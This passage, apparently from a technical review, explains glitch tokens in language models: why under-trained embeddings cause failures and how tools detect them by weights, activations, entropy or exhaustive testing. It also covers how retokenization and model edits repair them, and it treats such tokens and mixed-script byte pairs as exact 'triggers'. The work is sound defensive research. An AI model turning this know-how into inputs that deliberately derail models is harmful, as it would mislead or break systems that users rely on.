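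An output vector like this gives the token a very low score in almost any context, so a model rarely produces it. The low score doesn't explain why the model can't repeat the string, because the model could write " SolidGoldMagikarp" with several ordinary tokens if it had learned the spelling from its training text. A model can therefore have two separate faults with the same token, getting no useful information from it as input and rarely producing it as output.

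### When one vector does both jobs

Weight tying uses one vector as both a token's embedding and its output vector, which saves memory, especially in small models. The two sets of vectors can make up 73% of the parameters (adjustable numbers) in an untied model with 70 million parameters, but only about 9% in one with 2.8 billion.

With weight tying, training does more than shrink the embedding of an absent token. The embedding gets no gradient from the input side, but the output side keeps pushing it away from the average hidden state. When the token appears in a prompt, the model receives as input a vector that training shaped only to make that token unlikely to be predicted.

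Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, show that the output side dominates even across the vocabulary as a whole. They compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B, using the linear transformation that best aligned their vectors. The tied vectors had an average similarity of 0.719 with the untied model's output vectors and 0.525 with its embeddings (1 means the same direction). Early in a tied model's training, about 70% of the gradient came from the output side. Multiplying the input side's gradient by five made the vectors slightly more like embeddings, which suggests that the imbalance is a cause of their similarity to output vectors.

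These comparisons rest on single training runs, and the two OLMo models had different versions of the training data. For tokens absent from the training data, though, the conclusion doesn't depend on the comparisons. These tokens never appear as inputs during training, so all of their gradient comes from the output side.

Which of the two histories applies depends on whether the model's input and output embeddings are tied. Among recent models, *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 as tied and DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 as untied. Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters are tied, and those with 8 billion or more are untied. So unlearned embeddings today tend to be shrunken and random in large models and shaped by the output side in small ones.

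### Are glitch tokens at the centre?

Rumbelow and Watkins first noticed glitch tokens near the centroid, the average position of the whole vocabulary. Their measurements for three models suggest that this position alone doesn't explain the glitches.

| Model | Weight tying | Typical distance of listed odd tokens from the centroid | Average distance of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | yes | 1.53–1.54 | 3.39 |
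| GPT2-xl | yes | 3.32–3.34 | 1.84 |
| GPT-J | no | 0.062–0.063 | 1.00 |

In GPT-J, the odd tokens are about sixteen times closer to the centroid than the average token. In GPT2-small they are also among the closest, but in GPT2-xl they are among the farthest. The tokens nearest the centroid in GPT2-xl are ordinary ones such as " It" and " That". GPT2-xl still failed to repeat about half of the odd tokens, so being far from the centroid does not prevent the failure.

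Even in GPT2-small, the pattern has exceptions. The online-shop tokens "quickShip" and "inventoryQuantity" have numbers only four apart, but "quickShip" is 1.53 from the centroid, one of the closest, and "inventoryQuantity" is 5.23 away, one of the farthest.

The tokens for the 13 bytes that valid UTF-8 never uses are a better reference point than the centroid, because they are untrained by construction. Several of them appear in Rumbelow and Watkins's list for each model. In GPT-J they are between 0.0626 and 0.0635 from the centroid, and " SolidGoldMagikarp" is at 0.0628. In GPT2-small they are among the tokens closest to the centroid, along with " TheNitrome" and "quickShip". In GPT2-xl they are among the farthest, again with " TheNitrome".

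So the odd tokens are as far from the centroid as tokens that can't have occurred in proper text, whatever that distance is in a given model. The centroid itself probably plays no role. We would expect equal distances if training had treated these tokens alike, but they don't prove that the tokens lie close together, since points on opposite sides of a sphere are equally far from its centre.

For GPT-J, the simplest explanation is that the embeddings of absent tokens are all close to zero, and that zero happens to be close to the centroid. Embeddings that started small and never moved would look much the same. It is less clear why the two GPT-2 models differ. The output side pushes absent tokens in a shared direction, but the derivation doesn't determine where they end up relative to the other tokens. Rumbelow and Watkins thought different starting values might be responsible, which one could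 check with copies of the models saved early in training.

Geometry also explains how Rumbelow and Watkins noticed the tokens. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, points near the middle tend to be among the nearest neighbours of many other points, an effect known as hubness. When Rumbelow and Watkins listed the tokens closest to almost any token, the anomalous ones kept turning up, but this doesn't indicate a hidden connection in meaning.

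### What the rest of the model does with the vector

Retokenization provides the best evidence that the vector causes the problem. Tang and colleagues searched for the best way to split each glitch token into normal tokens, then replaced only the glitch token in the input with that split. This repaired 85% of the glitch tokens across ten models. If the strings themselves were the problem, splitting the same text differently would not have helped. The remaining 15% may have other causes, such as strings whose letters are hard to count however one splits them.

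It is much less clear how a bad vector leads to a particular bad answer. Perhaps the simplest explanation is that the vector is noise. The layers have never received anything like it, so they respond to whatever familiar features it resembles, and the answer is arbitrary. This fits the unstable answers at temperature 0, but it fits less well with answers related to the string, such as "Deity" for " Dragonbound", which suggest that the token had some training.

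A more specific version of this idea, for tied models, is that the embedding of an absent token contains a strong component that means "don't predict this". That component is useful for scoring tokens, but it makes the embedding a strange input and may cause the later layers to go wrong. This could explain some of GPT-2's behaviour. We don't know whether it applies to GPT-3, which gave the most famous answers, because OpenAI has not published that model's embeddings. For the same reason, no one outside OpenAI can check Rumbelow and Watkins's guess that " newcom" kept appearing in GPT-3's answers because it has a privileged position among the embeddings. GPT-2 and GPT-J do not show the " newcom" pattern.

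A rival view is that the model mostly ignores the token and relies on its neighbours. Garbled characters, stray usernames and spam rarely help predict the next words, so training would favour giving them little weight. In informal trials, someone inserted the token of 64 garbled characters into "Paris is the capital of", and GPT-2 often continued with a passage about a capital city, much as it did without the token. But "ertodd", a fragment of " petertodd" and part of a Bitcoin developer's name, sometimes turned the text towards cryptocurrency. Unlike the garbled characters, it is very useful for predicting what comes next.

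Skipping would explain why GPT-4 tends to behave as though the token were not there, and why DeepSeek-V3 answers the "John Nameeee" question as it does. It would also explain why requests to repeat a string produce strange results. The model can do without the token in an ordinary sentence, but a request to repeat the string depends on a token that gives the model no usable information.

A measurement by Tang and colleagues is consistent with this. In natural texts containing glitch tokens, their repair made the text after the token only 3.8% more predictable, so the tokens had apparently done little harm there. However, their broad definition of glitch tokens covers many mild cases, and a few tokens could do serious damage without changing the average much.

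Studies of models' internals have not yet settled whether glitch tokens act as noise or are skipped. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) describes results from work on GlitchProber, a tool for finding and repairing glitch tokens. In that work, glitch tokens clearly changed a model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, and the activity of its middle layers. But both noise and skipping would change the attention patterns. To tell them apart, researchers would have to measure whether later tokens draw less on the glitch token than on a normal token in the same place, and whether removing the glitch token from the calculation leaves the answer the same.

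The two views may also both be right, for different tokens. A model trained on a token thousands of times in useless contexts could have learned to skip it. It can't have learned to skip a token that never appeared in training, but it might still do so if the token's vector happened to resemble those of tokens it does skip. The difference matters for triggers because skipping is learned in training, whereas a response to noise is not.

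## How many glitch tokens are there, and how are they found?

Researchers can look for glitch tokens without knowing how a bad vector leads to a bad answer. Tokens that were rare in training usually have vectors of unusual length or direction, so anyone with the model's weights can rank the whole vocabulary by how unusual each token's vectors are. The other approach is to put tokens in prompts and check the model's answers, which also catches faults with other causes. The two approaches give very different totals, and even for closely related models, published counts range from less than 0.1% of the vocabulary to about 20%.

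### Reading the weights

Land and Bartolo's 2024 method begins with the tokenizer. They turn each token into text and tokenize that text again. If this gives a different token number, ordinary text can't produce the token, so they set it aside. They also set aside tokens that stand for only part of a character, because building a test prompt around them is hard.

They then give each remaining token a score. In models with weight tying, the score relies on the direction in which the output vectors of absent tokens drift during training. To find this direction, they need a few tokens that are almost certainly untrained, such as placeholders that the developers reserved for later use. If *R* is this reference set, |*R*| is the number of tokens in it and **u**ᵢ is the output vector of token *i*, the average reference vector is

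**r** = (1/|*R*|) Σ **u**ᵢ, summed over all *i* in *R*.

The score of a token *v* is the cosine distance between its output vector and **r**:

*d*(*v*) = 1 − (**u**ᵥ · **r**) / (‖**u**ᵥ‖ ‖**r**‖)

Here ‖**r**‖ is the length of **r**. The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. Suppose a model's vectors have two numbers each and **r** is (−3, 0). A token at (−4, 1) has a distance of 0.03, which makes it a strong candidate for a glitch token, while one at (1, 2) has a distance of 1.45.

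In untied models, weight decay shrinks the embeddings of tokens absent from training, so Land and Bartolo simply rank tokens by the length of their embeddings, without a reference set.

The scores don't determine where under-trained tokens end and normal ones begin, so Land and Bartolo take the most suspicious 2% of tokens and test each with three prompts. The first describes a device that repeats its input and gives about 20 examples of it copying the token. The second asks what the token means, after an example in which the answer starts by repeating the string it was asked about. The third is a sentence about a phrase that repeats indefinitely, followed by the token several times in a row. A normal token is very likely to come next in all three. They count a token as under-trained if the model gives it a probability below 1% every time.

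Running the prompts on all 49,575 eligible tokens of OLMo v1.7, to check whether the 2% limit misses many, confirmed 191 tokens. Testing only the top 2% had already found 175 of them. Five versions of the score gave totals between 175 and 179, so the exact choice made little difference.

Across the models tested, the confirmed tokens typically make up 0.1–1% of the vocabulary. AI21's Jamba v0.1 has only 6 in a vocabulary of 65,536, while Qwen1.5 32B has 2,450 out of 151,646, or 1.6%. Because 83% of the candidates tested in Qwen1.5 32B were under-trained, the 2% limit probably excluded other under-trained tokens.

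The prompts can also misclassify tokens. Jamba's start-of-text marker was clearly in its training input, but the model almost never had to produce it. Jamba gave the marker a probability of about one in 100 million, so it looks untrained by this test. Probably more often, the prompts miss a glitch token, because after 20 examples a model may copy a token that would still cause errors in an ordinary prompt. Land and Bartolo acknowledge that their strict threshold rejects some tokens that cause wrong behaviour, so their totals are probably conservative.

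### Shortcuts for testing behaviour

Between 2023 and 2024, several groups looked for ways to find glitch tokens without testing a model's whole vocabulary. Two of the tools, GlitchHunter and GlitchProber, were evaluated on precision (the share of flagged tokens that are glitch tokens by the study's own test) and recall (the share of all such tokens that the tool finds).

GlitchHunter, a tool by Li and colleagues, relies on their observation that glitch tokens lie close together in the embedding space. It links each token to its 50 nearest neighbours and uses a clustering algorithm to split the resulting network into tightly connected groups. It then tests a random 5% of each group on the model, drops the groups whose samples look normal and clusters the remaining tokens again. When there are no more groups to drop, it reports all remaining tokens as glitch tokens.

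On eight open models, GlitchHunter had an average precision of 99.4% and a recall of 63.2%. It missed more than a third of the glitch tokens, presumably because those tokens were not in the dense groups. It took between 41 minutes and about two hours per model, compared with four to eleven hours for testing every token.

*GlitchProber* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the model's internal activity, which differs most between glitch and normal tokens in the later layers. The tool prompts the model to repeat a random 10% of the vocabulary and records this activity for each token. It then compresses the records to 75 numbers per token and trains a simple classifier to distinguish the tokens that the model repeated from those it didn't. The classifier sorts the rest of the vocabulary, and the tool prompts the model to repeat each flagged token.

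The tool took 89 minutes on average for five open models, compared with about 27 hours for an exhaustive search. Most of the saving comes from running the model once per token instead of the roughly 20 times needed for a full answer. The tool found 64.5% of the glitch tokens (its recall). Its precision was 100% by construction, because it discards any token that the model can repeat, and Zhang and colleagues define a glitch token as one that the model can't repeat. Without this check, the results were much worse on every model for which they report this comparison.

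Zhang and colleagues also tested GlitchHunter and measured a recall of only 30% on Llama-2-7b-chat, compared with the 65% that Li and colleagues had measured on the same model. GlitchHunter found more tokens in the later test (1,955, compared with about 1,494), but its recall was lower because Zhang and colleagues counted far more tokens as glitches. Recall scores are therefore hard to compare between studies.

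Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, search for tokens that leave the model undecided. Their prompt asks the model to repeat a token and supplies the beginning of the answer, so that the token itself should come next. They then compute the entropy of the model's prediction, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over the vocabulary:

*H*(*t*) = −Σ *p*ᵥ log *p*ᵥ

Here *t* is the token in the prompt, and the sum covers every token *v* that could come next. If the model gives one token a probability of 1, the entropy is 0. If it gives four tokens a probability of 1/4 each, the entropy is log 4, or about 1.39.

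Computing this for every token would take about as long as testing them all, so GlitchMiner estimates it. It starts from a token *t*₀ with embedding **e**₀ and computes the gradient **g**, which describes how the entropy would change if the embedding moved slightly. For a nearby token *t* with embedding **e**, the estimate is

*H*(*t*) ≈ *H*(*t*₀) + **g** · (**e** − **e**₀)

This is accurate only over short distances, so the tool considers just the 32 nearest neighbours. It tests the eight with the highest estimates, then continues from the one with the highest actual entropy. To reduce false alarms, Wu and colleagues count a token as a glitch only if all three of their prompt wordings fail to get the model to repeat it.

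GlitchMiner was tested on ten open models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi-3 and Mistral families. On average, 612 of the first 1,000 tokens it selected were glitch tokens, as were 980 of the first 2,000. Wu and colleagues report an improvement of slightly more than 10% over earlier methods. They measure efficiency by the number of tokens tested rather than by time.

Searching by entropy may be slow to find, or may miss, glitch tokens that have one consistent effect, and these are more like planted triggers than tokens that produce something different each time. When a token always leads to the same wrong answer, as " SolidGoldMagikarp" led to "distribute", the model may be quite certain of what to write. The token's entropy could then be low, and GlitchMiner would reach it late or not at all.

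### Testing every token

For the newest counts, Tang and colleagues ran every entry in ten vocabularies through GlitchQuiz, a test from *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (2026), a paper by several of the same researchers. GlitchQuiz uses the same three tasks as Li and colleagues (repetition, spelling and length) but with more prompt variants.

To pass, the model must repeat the token byte for byte, spell it with the right characters in the right order, and give the correct number. A token counts as a glitch if the model fails any of the three tasks. Testing all 262,144 tokens of Gemma-4-31B takes nearly 790,000 questions. The test itself defines which tokens are glitches, so precision and recall don't apply.

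By this definition, glitch tokens make up between 11.9% of the vocabulary (in Qwen3.8-27B) and 19.5% (in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2). In the Llama and Gemma families, the larger model had fewer glitch tokens than the smaller one with the same vocabulary. For example, the share was 17.2% in Llama-3.1-8B and 12.4% in Llama-3.1-70B. But Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had a higher share (14.2%) than the smaller Qwen3.6-27B (12.5%).

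The ten models include recent ones, such as Gemma 4, two versions of Qwen3.6 and GLM-4.7-Flash, and older ones such as Llama 3.1. All are open models, and none is among the strongest available today. Tang and colleagues switched off the Qwen models' written reasoning, which might have helped with spelling and counting.

### When the weights are secret

GlitchHunter needs a model's embeddings, GlitchProber its internal activity and GlitchMiner its gradients, so none of them works on a model available only through its developer's website or programming interface. If the tokenizer is public, researchers can still ask the model to repeat every token, as Rumbelow and Watkins did with GPT-3, but starting with a list of suspected glitch tokens takes fewer queries.

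Land and Bartolo chose candidate glitch tokens for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from open models that had adopted or extended the same tokenizer. Strings that were under-trained in those models, such as " ForCanBeConverted" and "$PostalCodesNL", were likely to cause problems in OpenAI's models too. Land and Bartolo put the strings in a Python list named "passwords" and asked the model to move each one to its own line without changing it. This prompt produced fewer false alarms than the others they tried. All the OpenAI models older than GPT-4o mishandled many of the strings.

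Researchers testing Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had only the tokenizer of an older version, Claude 2. They searched it for long tokens contained in even longer ones, such as "TrileptonPatTuple" in "TrileptonPatTupleMC", because fragments like this are often under-trained. Some of the tokens they found caused errors in Claude 2.1, but none did in Claude 3, which apparently has a different tokenizer. Without a current tokenizer, it is hard to guess which strings to try.

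The same method can also give clues about where a model came from. One model that the company Mistral offered through its interface could not repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2. This fitted other evidence that the model was derived from Llama 2.

These results are from 2024, and there is much less evidence for today's closed models. For GPT-6, Tang and colleagues cite a user's bug report about endless repetition, and for Claude Opus 5 they cite a forum post. Reports like these may be enough to show that a fault exists, but not how common it is.

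### Why the counts differ so much

The Llama family allows a rough comparison, shown in the table below. The two counts based on probability are from Land and Bartolo. The GlitchHunter figure is an estimate from the number of tokens the tool found and its recall, as reported by Li and colleagues. The GlitchProber figure is from Zhang and colleagues, and the last two are from Tang and colleagues.

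| Model | Test | Glitch tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Probability below 1% in repetitive prompts | 20 | 0.06% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | GlitchHunter's test | about 2,300 | 7% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | GlitchProber's test (one request to repeat) | 6,425 | 20% |
| Llama 3 8B | Probability below 1% in repetitive prompts | 556 | 0.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GlitchQuiz, repetition only | 11,733 | 9% |
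| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GlitchQuiz, any of three tasks | 22,026 | 17% |

Land and Bartolo tested the versions without chatbot training, so the models in the table are not all the same. But the difference between 20 and 6,425 is far too large for that alone to explain, and even the two counts for Llama-2-7b-chat differ almost threefold.

Letter counting explains only part of the high count. Language models are notoriously bad at it, and under the three-task definition one wrong number is enough to make a token a glitch. But Tang and colleagues report that tokens that failed only the letter-counting task make up between 15% and 29% of the total, depending on the model. If we count only failures to repeat the token, 7–10% of each vocabulary still qualifies, which is about ten times the typical share in Land and Bartolo's results, or more.

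Much of the remaining gap probably comes from how each test defines a failure to repeat. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 30% and a wrong token 40%, it writes the wrong one at temperature 0, so the correct token fails GlitchQuiz. By Land and Bartolo's standard, that token is not under-trained, since 30% is far above their threshold of 1%. Their prompts also make the task much easier, because the model can copy from many examples instead of responding to a single request.

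The count also depends on how a test scores the model's output and which tokens it includes. Land and Bartolo noticed that models often drop a token's leading space after a quotation mark, even when the token is normal. They varied the spacing in their prompts to allow for this, but a test that requires every byte to match may count the missing space as an error. Tang and colleagues also included tokens that stand for part of a character, which Land and Bartolo excluded.

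GlitchHunter's count is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues define a glitch token by the same three tasks, but their results imply that GPT2-small has only about 350. Such a small model is unlikely to be able to both spell the other 50,000 tokens and give their lengths, so this part of the study probably used only the repetition task.

### Which tokens could be triggers?

Land and Bartolo's definition identifies a likely cause of glitches. If a token passes their test, there is good reason to think the model hardly learned it. But the method can miss tokens that were common in training and still cause trouble, like the run of 64 garbled characters in GPT-2's vocabulary. It also shows very little about what the model does with a confirmed token in an ordinary prompt.

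By contrast, the three-task definition is too broad, because it covers faults with any cause, including ones too mild to matter. Li and colleagues found that more than 2% of the tokens in three large collections of chatbot instructions and conversations were glitch tokens. Tokens that common are probably not all under-trained.

A comparison of two Llama 2 chat models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, supports this. They have the same tokenizer and training data, so the same tokens should be absent from training in both. Yet by Li and colleagues' count, only about a third of the tokens that were glitches in either model were glitches in both. Most of the failures must therefore have had some other cause, such as a difficult string that one model barely gets right and the other barely gets wrong.

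Tang and colleagues defend the length task by pointing out that at least 80% of each vocabulary passes it, so the models aren't simply unable to count. That's fair, but a wrong count still isn't a glitch in any interesting sense, because some strings are harder to count than others, just as some words are harder to spell.

A trigger is defined by what it switches on, so it makes sense to define glitch tokens here by behaviour, using stricter criteria than the three-task test. The model should fail to repeat the token across several wordings of the request, as Wu and colleagues require. Someone must also be able to produce the token by typing ordinary text. Finally, the fault should disappear when the model receives the same text as different tokens, since otherwise the string itself may be difficult. Under-training would then be a possible explanation for the fault rather than part of the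 definition.

No count above meets all of these conditions, but the figures for Qwen3.8-27B give an idea of the scale. The model failed to repeat 16,884 tokens, and retokenization repaired about 85% of them. So roughly 14,300 tokens, or 5.8% of the vocabulary, seem to fail because of the token rather than the text. Counting only tokens that fail under several prompt wordings would reduce this number, perhaps by a lot. Land and Bartolo's typical share of 0.1–1% would be about 250 to 2,500 tokens in a vocabulary of this size.

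## How exactly must the text match for the glitch to appear?

Adding or deleting a single space can switch the glitch on or off. When Li and colleagues asked Text-Davinci-003 about "The Nitrome", the name of a game studio, it gave an appropriate answer. When they removed the space, its answer was about curry dishes. The tokenizer splits "Nitrome" into "Nit" and "rome" when the space is present, but "TheNitrome" is a single token, which Land and Bartolo identify as a leftover from building " TheNitromeFan". The "fortawesome" example also compares one glitch token with two normal tokens.

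Other near misses give messier results. In 2023, someone asked Text-Davinci-003 to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp" and got the word "disperse". When they removed the space before the name, they got "solid sectarian". Without the space, the tokenizer splits the name into "Solid" and "GoldMagikarp", and "GoldMagikarp" was itself on Rumbelow and Watkins's original list of anomalous tokens. The model apparently reproduced "Solid" correctly and garbled the rest, so the second error doesn't show that the original trigger tolerates a missing space.

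The same person also asked for "GoldMagikarp" alone, and the model repeated it without trouble, but that prompt had a space before the name. The tokenizer joins a space to the letter after it early on, so the model almost certainly received " Gold" and some smaller pieces instead of the glitch token. Each of the three results comes from a single run, but they all make sense given the tokens.

### Why one character matters so much

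The model looks up a token's embedding by its number, so the letters in the token play no part. " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "SolidGoldMagikarp" contain the same 17 letters, but the first, which starts with a space, is token 43453, and the second is two other tokens, each with its own embedding. Text either produces token 43453 or doesn't, so there is no partial match.

How the tokenizer splits the text hardly matters for ordinary words. A model that has learned from enough text gets much the same information from the token "low" as from "l", "o" and "w". With a glitch token, only the smaller pieces are well trained. The abrupt change in behaviour therefore depends both on the tokenizer switching to a completely different input and on one of the two inputs carrying very little information.

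The 18 characters of the token " SolidGoldMagikarp", including the leading space, must match exactly, but the text around them can vary a great deal. An edit removes the token only if it changes how the tokenizer splits that stretch of text. The tokenizer of GPT-2 and GPT-3 separates letters from punctuation before it merges anything, so a comma after the name leaves the token in place. A misspelling or a hyphen inside the name removes it. So does an opening quotation mark directly before the name, because it replaces the space, although the token "GoldMagikarp" then appears instead.

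### The same text in different tokens

"TheNitrome" and "The Nitrome" differ in both text and tokens, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. Perhaps the version with the space is just a more familiar way to write the name. Tang and colleagues avoid this problem by retokenizing the same text.

They first deleted the final merge that forms each glitch token. This repaired 37% of the glitch tokens in Llama-3.1-8B and 41% in Qwen3.8-27B, but it also broke 9.7% of Llama's normal tokens and 6.5% of Qwen's.

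Deleting more merges did not consistently help. When the tokenizer stopped two steps earlier, the repaired share fell to 33% for Llama and rose to 44% for Qwen. At three steps, the share was 38% for Llama and 39% for Qwen.

Their tool, GlitchPatch, replaces the number of each known glitch token with the numbers of several normal tokens that make up the same bytes, without changing the tokenizer. "rastructure" has eleven letters and therefore ten places to cut, which gives up to 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 possible replacements. Only those made entirely of normal tokens from the vocabulary are allowed.

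To find a good replacement, the tool treats each position in the string as a point and each normal token as a link between the points where it starts and ends. Every route from the start of the string to the end is a possible replacement. The tool ranks the routes by how often the model failed on their tokens, and on pairs of neighbouring tokens, in a few extra tests. It slightly penalises longer routes and lets a route add at most eight tokens.

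The tool tries the eight best routes in full prompts. Each candidate must pass one check each for repetition, spelling and length. It then goes through another twelve prompts, on which the tool has also tested the original token, and gets a score:

*U* = *N*_fix / 12 − 2 *N*_reg / *m*₊ − 0.02 *Δ* / 8

Here *N*_fix is the number of prompts that failed with the original token but succeed with the replacement, and *N*_reg is the number that succeeded with the original but fail with the replacement. *m*₊ is the number that succeeded with the original token, and *Δ* is the number of added tokens. A candidate needs a score above 0.05.

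Suppose the original token succeeded on six of the twelve prompts. A three-token replacement that fixes five of the six failures but breaks one of the six successes scores 5/12 − 2/6 − 0.005, or about 0.08, which is just enough. If it breaks two, the score is negative and the tool rejects it. The best candidate must then pass four prompts that the tool did not use to choose it.

The repair rate averaged 85.1% across ten models, ranging from 80.5% in Gemma-4-E4B to 91.0% in Llama-3.1-70B. The final test used different wordings from the search. No normal token got worse, but the design guarantees this because the model receives exactly the same numbers as before when a prompt contains no listed glitch token.

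Among tokens that the model had failed to repeat, the repaired share was 82.2%. This figure is more relevant to exactness than the 85.1%, because the latter includes tokens for which the model only miscounted the letters, and splitting any word into smaller pieces can make its letters easier to count.

Some of these repairs might be luck, since the tool can choose from eight candidates, but Tang and colleagues still repaired 72% of Qwen3.8-27B's glitch tokens with only one candidate per token, compared with 87.5% with eight. Removing the glitch token does not always fix the problem, because how the text is split also matters. On the three models where they tried it, splitting every glitch token into single characters or bytes repaired only 48–54%, even with no limit on length.

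### How well models read unusual cuts

Deleting merges broke some normal tokens, so retokenization may just change which strings the model gets wrong. To test this, we'd need to know how the model handles ordinary text split into tokens in unusual ways.

In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with three models trained to follow instructions and 20 benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense and mathematics. In one condition they cut the prompts at random into smaller tokens than usual, and in the other into single characters. The table shows how much of its normal score each model kept on average.

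| Model | Random smaller tokens | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The models generally did worse the more finely Zheng and colleagues cut the text, but the size of the drop varied widely between models. On a set of easy science questions, random cuts lowered Qwen's score from 94.4% to 92.2% and OLMo's from 85.4% to 48.4%.

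So unusual cuts usually make a model somewhat worse at ordinary text, but the right one usually repairs a glitch token. It would be hard to explain why retokenization helps so many glitch tokens if it only moved errors around. The comparison is imperfect because Zheng and colleagues used different tasks and did not search for the best cut. A closer control would apply GlitchPatch's search to normal tokens and count how many then fail.

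Splitting ordinary text into unusual tokens can also improve accuracy on some tasks. Llama's accuracy at counting letters rose from 66.5% to 73.5% when the prompt was split into single-character tokens. On sums with ten-digit numbers, its accuracy rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits in threes from the right, as people do, instead of from the left. A wrong letter count that disappears after retokenization is therefore poor evidence of a glitch token.

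Base models, which have not yet had instruction training, failed on unusual cuts. One, given a recipe request split into single characters, began its answer with "I aam glade tio hear". Zheng and colleagues think that base models mistake the unusual tokens for misspellings and imitate them. A model trained on separate turns for user and assistant can recognise the apparent misspellings without copying them into its answer.

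This limits where retokenization works as a test. If a base model such as GPT-2 or GPT-J fails on retokenized text, the unusual tokenization may be the reason, even if the text contains no glitch token.

### What about the tokens that stay broken?

In Qwen3.8-27B, GlitchPatch left 12.5% of the glitch tokens unrepaired. For 5.0%, no combination of normal tokens within the limit produced the same text, usually because the token was a single byte or another very short unit. The comparison is impossible for these tokens, so they are not evidence that the string itself is the problem.

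For another 5.6%, no replacement fixed enough prompts without breaking others. A further 1.7% passed all the tool's own checks but failed the final test, and the last 0.2% or so failed at other stages. Some of these failures were due to the tool's minimum score. When Tang and colleagues lowered it to zero, the repaired share rose from 87.5% to 90.2%.

The tool also succeeded more often when it had more replacements to choose from, repairing 85% of tokens with one to three possible replacements and 99% of those with more than 50. One would expect this if a good replacement usually exists but short tokens offer few to try. The evidence is indirect, though, because strings with many possible replacements also tend to be longer and may differ in other ways.

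That leaves perhaps one glitch token in fourteen that has possible replacements but no satisfactory one. Some of these are probably strings that are hard to handle in any form, such as long runs of symbols. Under the stricter definition used here, a fault that remains no matter which tokens spell the string wouldn't count as a glitch.

### Repairs inside the model

Other repair methods change the model instead of its input. GlitchEdit (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026, *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*) mixes a glitch token's embedding with those of up to ten normal neighbours, and needs no training. *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) adds trained weights, less than 0.1% of the total, to some of the model's later layers and activates them only when the prompt contains a token from a list. GlitchProber, which Zhang and colleagues designed to both find and repair glitch tokens, adjusts the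 activity of selected neurons towards the levels typical of normal tokens.

Tang and colleagues compared all four methods on their ten models, which have about 1.58 million normal tokens in total.

| Method | What it changes | Glitch tokens repaired | Normal tokens broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchPatch | Token numbers in the input | 85.1% | 0 |
| GlitchCleaner | Extra weights in later layers | 70.7% | 713 |
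| GlitchEdit | The token's embedding | 58.4% | 182 |
| GlitchProber | Activity of later layers | 24.6% | 382 |

The ranking deserves some caution because several of the researchers who produced it also developed GlitchPatch and GlitchEdit. In their own tests, Fan and colleagues report a repair rate of 86.9% for GlitchCleaner and about 50% for GlitchProber. They looked for glitch tokens with a single request to repeat the string, and they excluded tokens that ordinary text can't produce. They describe GlitchCleaner as lossless because the extra weights stay off for ordinary prompts, but this is hard to reconcile with the 713 broken tokens.

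GlitchEdit provides the most direct evidence about the cause. It changes only the vector of the glitch token, and this is enough to repair more than half of them. In those cases, the rest of the model was evidently able to do the task once it had a better vector to work with. (In models with weight tying, the edit also changes the token's output vector, so part of the improvement could come from there.)

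GlitchCleaner shows how easily software can make a trigger exact. Its extra weights switch on only when the prompt contains one of the listed token numbers. A simple comparison of numbers decides this, so the network does not have to learn the boundary.

### When two normal tokens fail together

Some triggers consist of two tokens that each work well in their usual surroundings. In *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2024) built such pairs from tokens that contain an incomplete character. One example is "ट能", a Hindi letter followed by a Chinese character, each three bytes long. Qwen2.5's tokenizer splits this text inside the Hindi letter, so one token has the letter's first two bytes and the other has its last byte and the whole Chinese character.

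When Jang and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 what the phrase meant, it wrote about a broken character followed by a Korean syllable. When they split the same text between the two characters, the model correctly described the first as a consonant in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi.

To rule out under-training, they ranked each model's vocabulary with Land and Bartolo's measures and used only tokens from the better-trained half. They chose pairs that mix two scripts, because such pairs are unlikely to have occurred in training. They tested 100 pairs per model (71 for Mistral-Nemo) and counted a failure only if the model could not repeat the phrase in any of four prompts. For comparison, they built other pairs from complete tokens that were about as well trained. Finally, they retested the original phrases with the token boundaries placed between characters.

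| Model | Incomplete tokens | Complete tokens | Incomplete-token phrases, cut between characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 0% | 5% |
| Exaone 3.0 7.8B | 77% | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 33% | 0% | 12% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 73% | 1% | 1% |
| Command-R | 49% | 8% | 55% |

For Llama, Qwen and Mistral-Nemo, the tokenizer's own cut clearly causes most of the failures. The new cut was at a disadvantage because it gives the model more tokens to copy, in a sequence the tokenizer would never produce. Exaone still failed on half of the phrases, so mixed scripts themselves seem to be difficult for that model. Command-R did slightly worse with the new cut. Jang and colleagues could not explain this, though they suggest that Command-R's much larger vocabulary may have affected how well it learned its tokens.

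These pairs are stricter triggers than single glitch tokens, because two particular tokens have to occur side by side. There are also many more of them, since Llama 3.1's 1,224 incomplete tokens can form about 71,000 valid pairs. We can't apply the 48% failure rate to all of those pairs, because Jang and colleagues deliberately chose improbable ones.

### How reliably does a token fail?

Even when the text matches a glitch token exactly, the model doesn't always fail. Tang and colleagues found about 265,000 glitch tokens in their ten models, but the models could repeat 45% of them and failed only at spelling or length. In Qwen3.8-27B, only about 0.1% of the glitch tokens failed all twelve of the prompts that GlitchPatch uses to compare replacements, though some of these prompts are easy to get right by chance, such as the one that asks whether a string's length falls within a given range.

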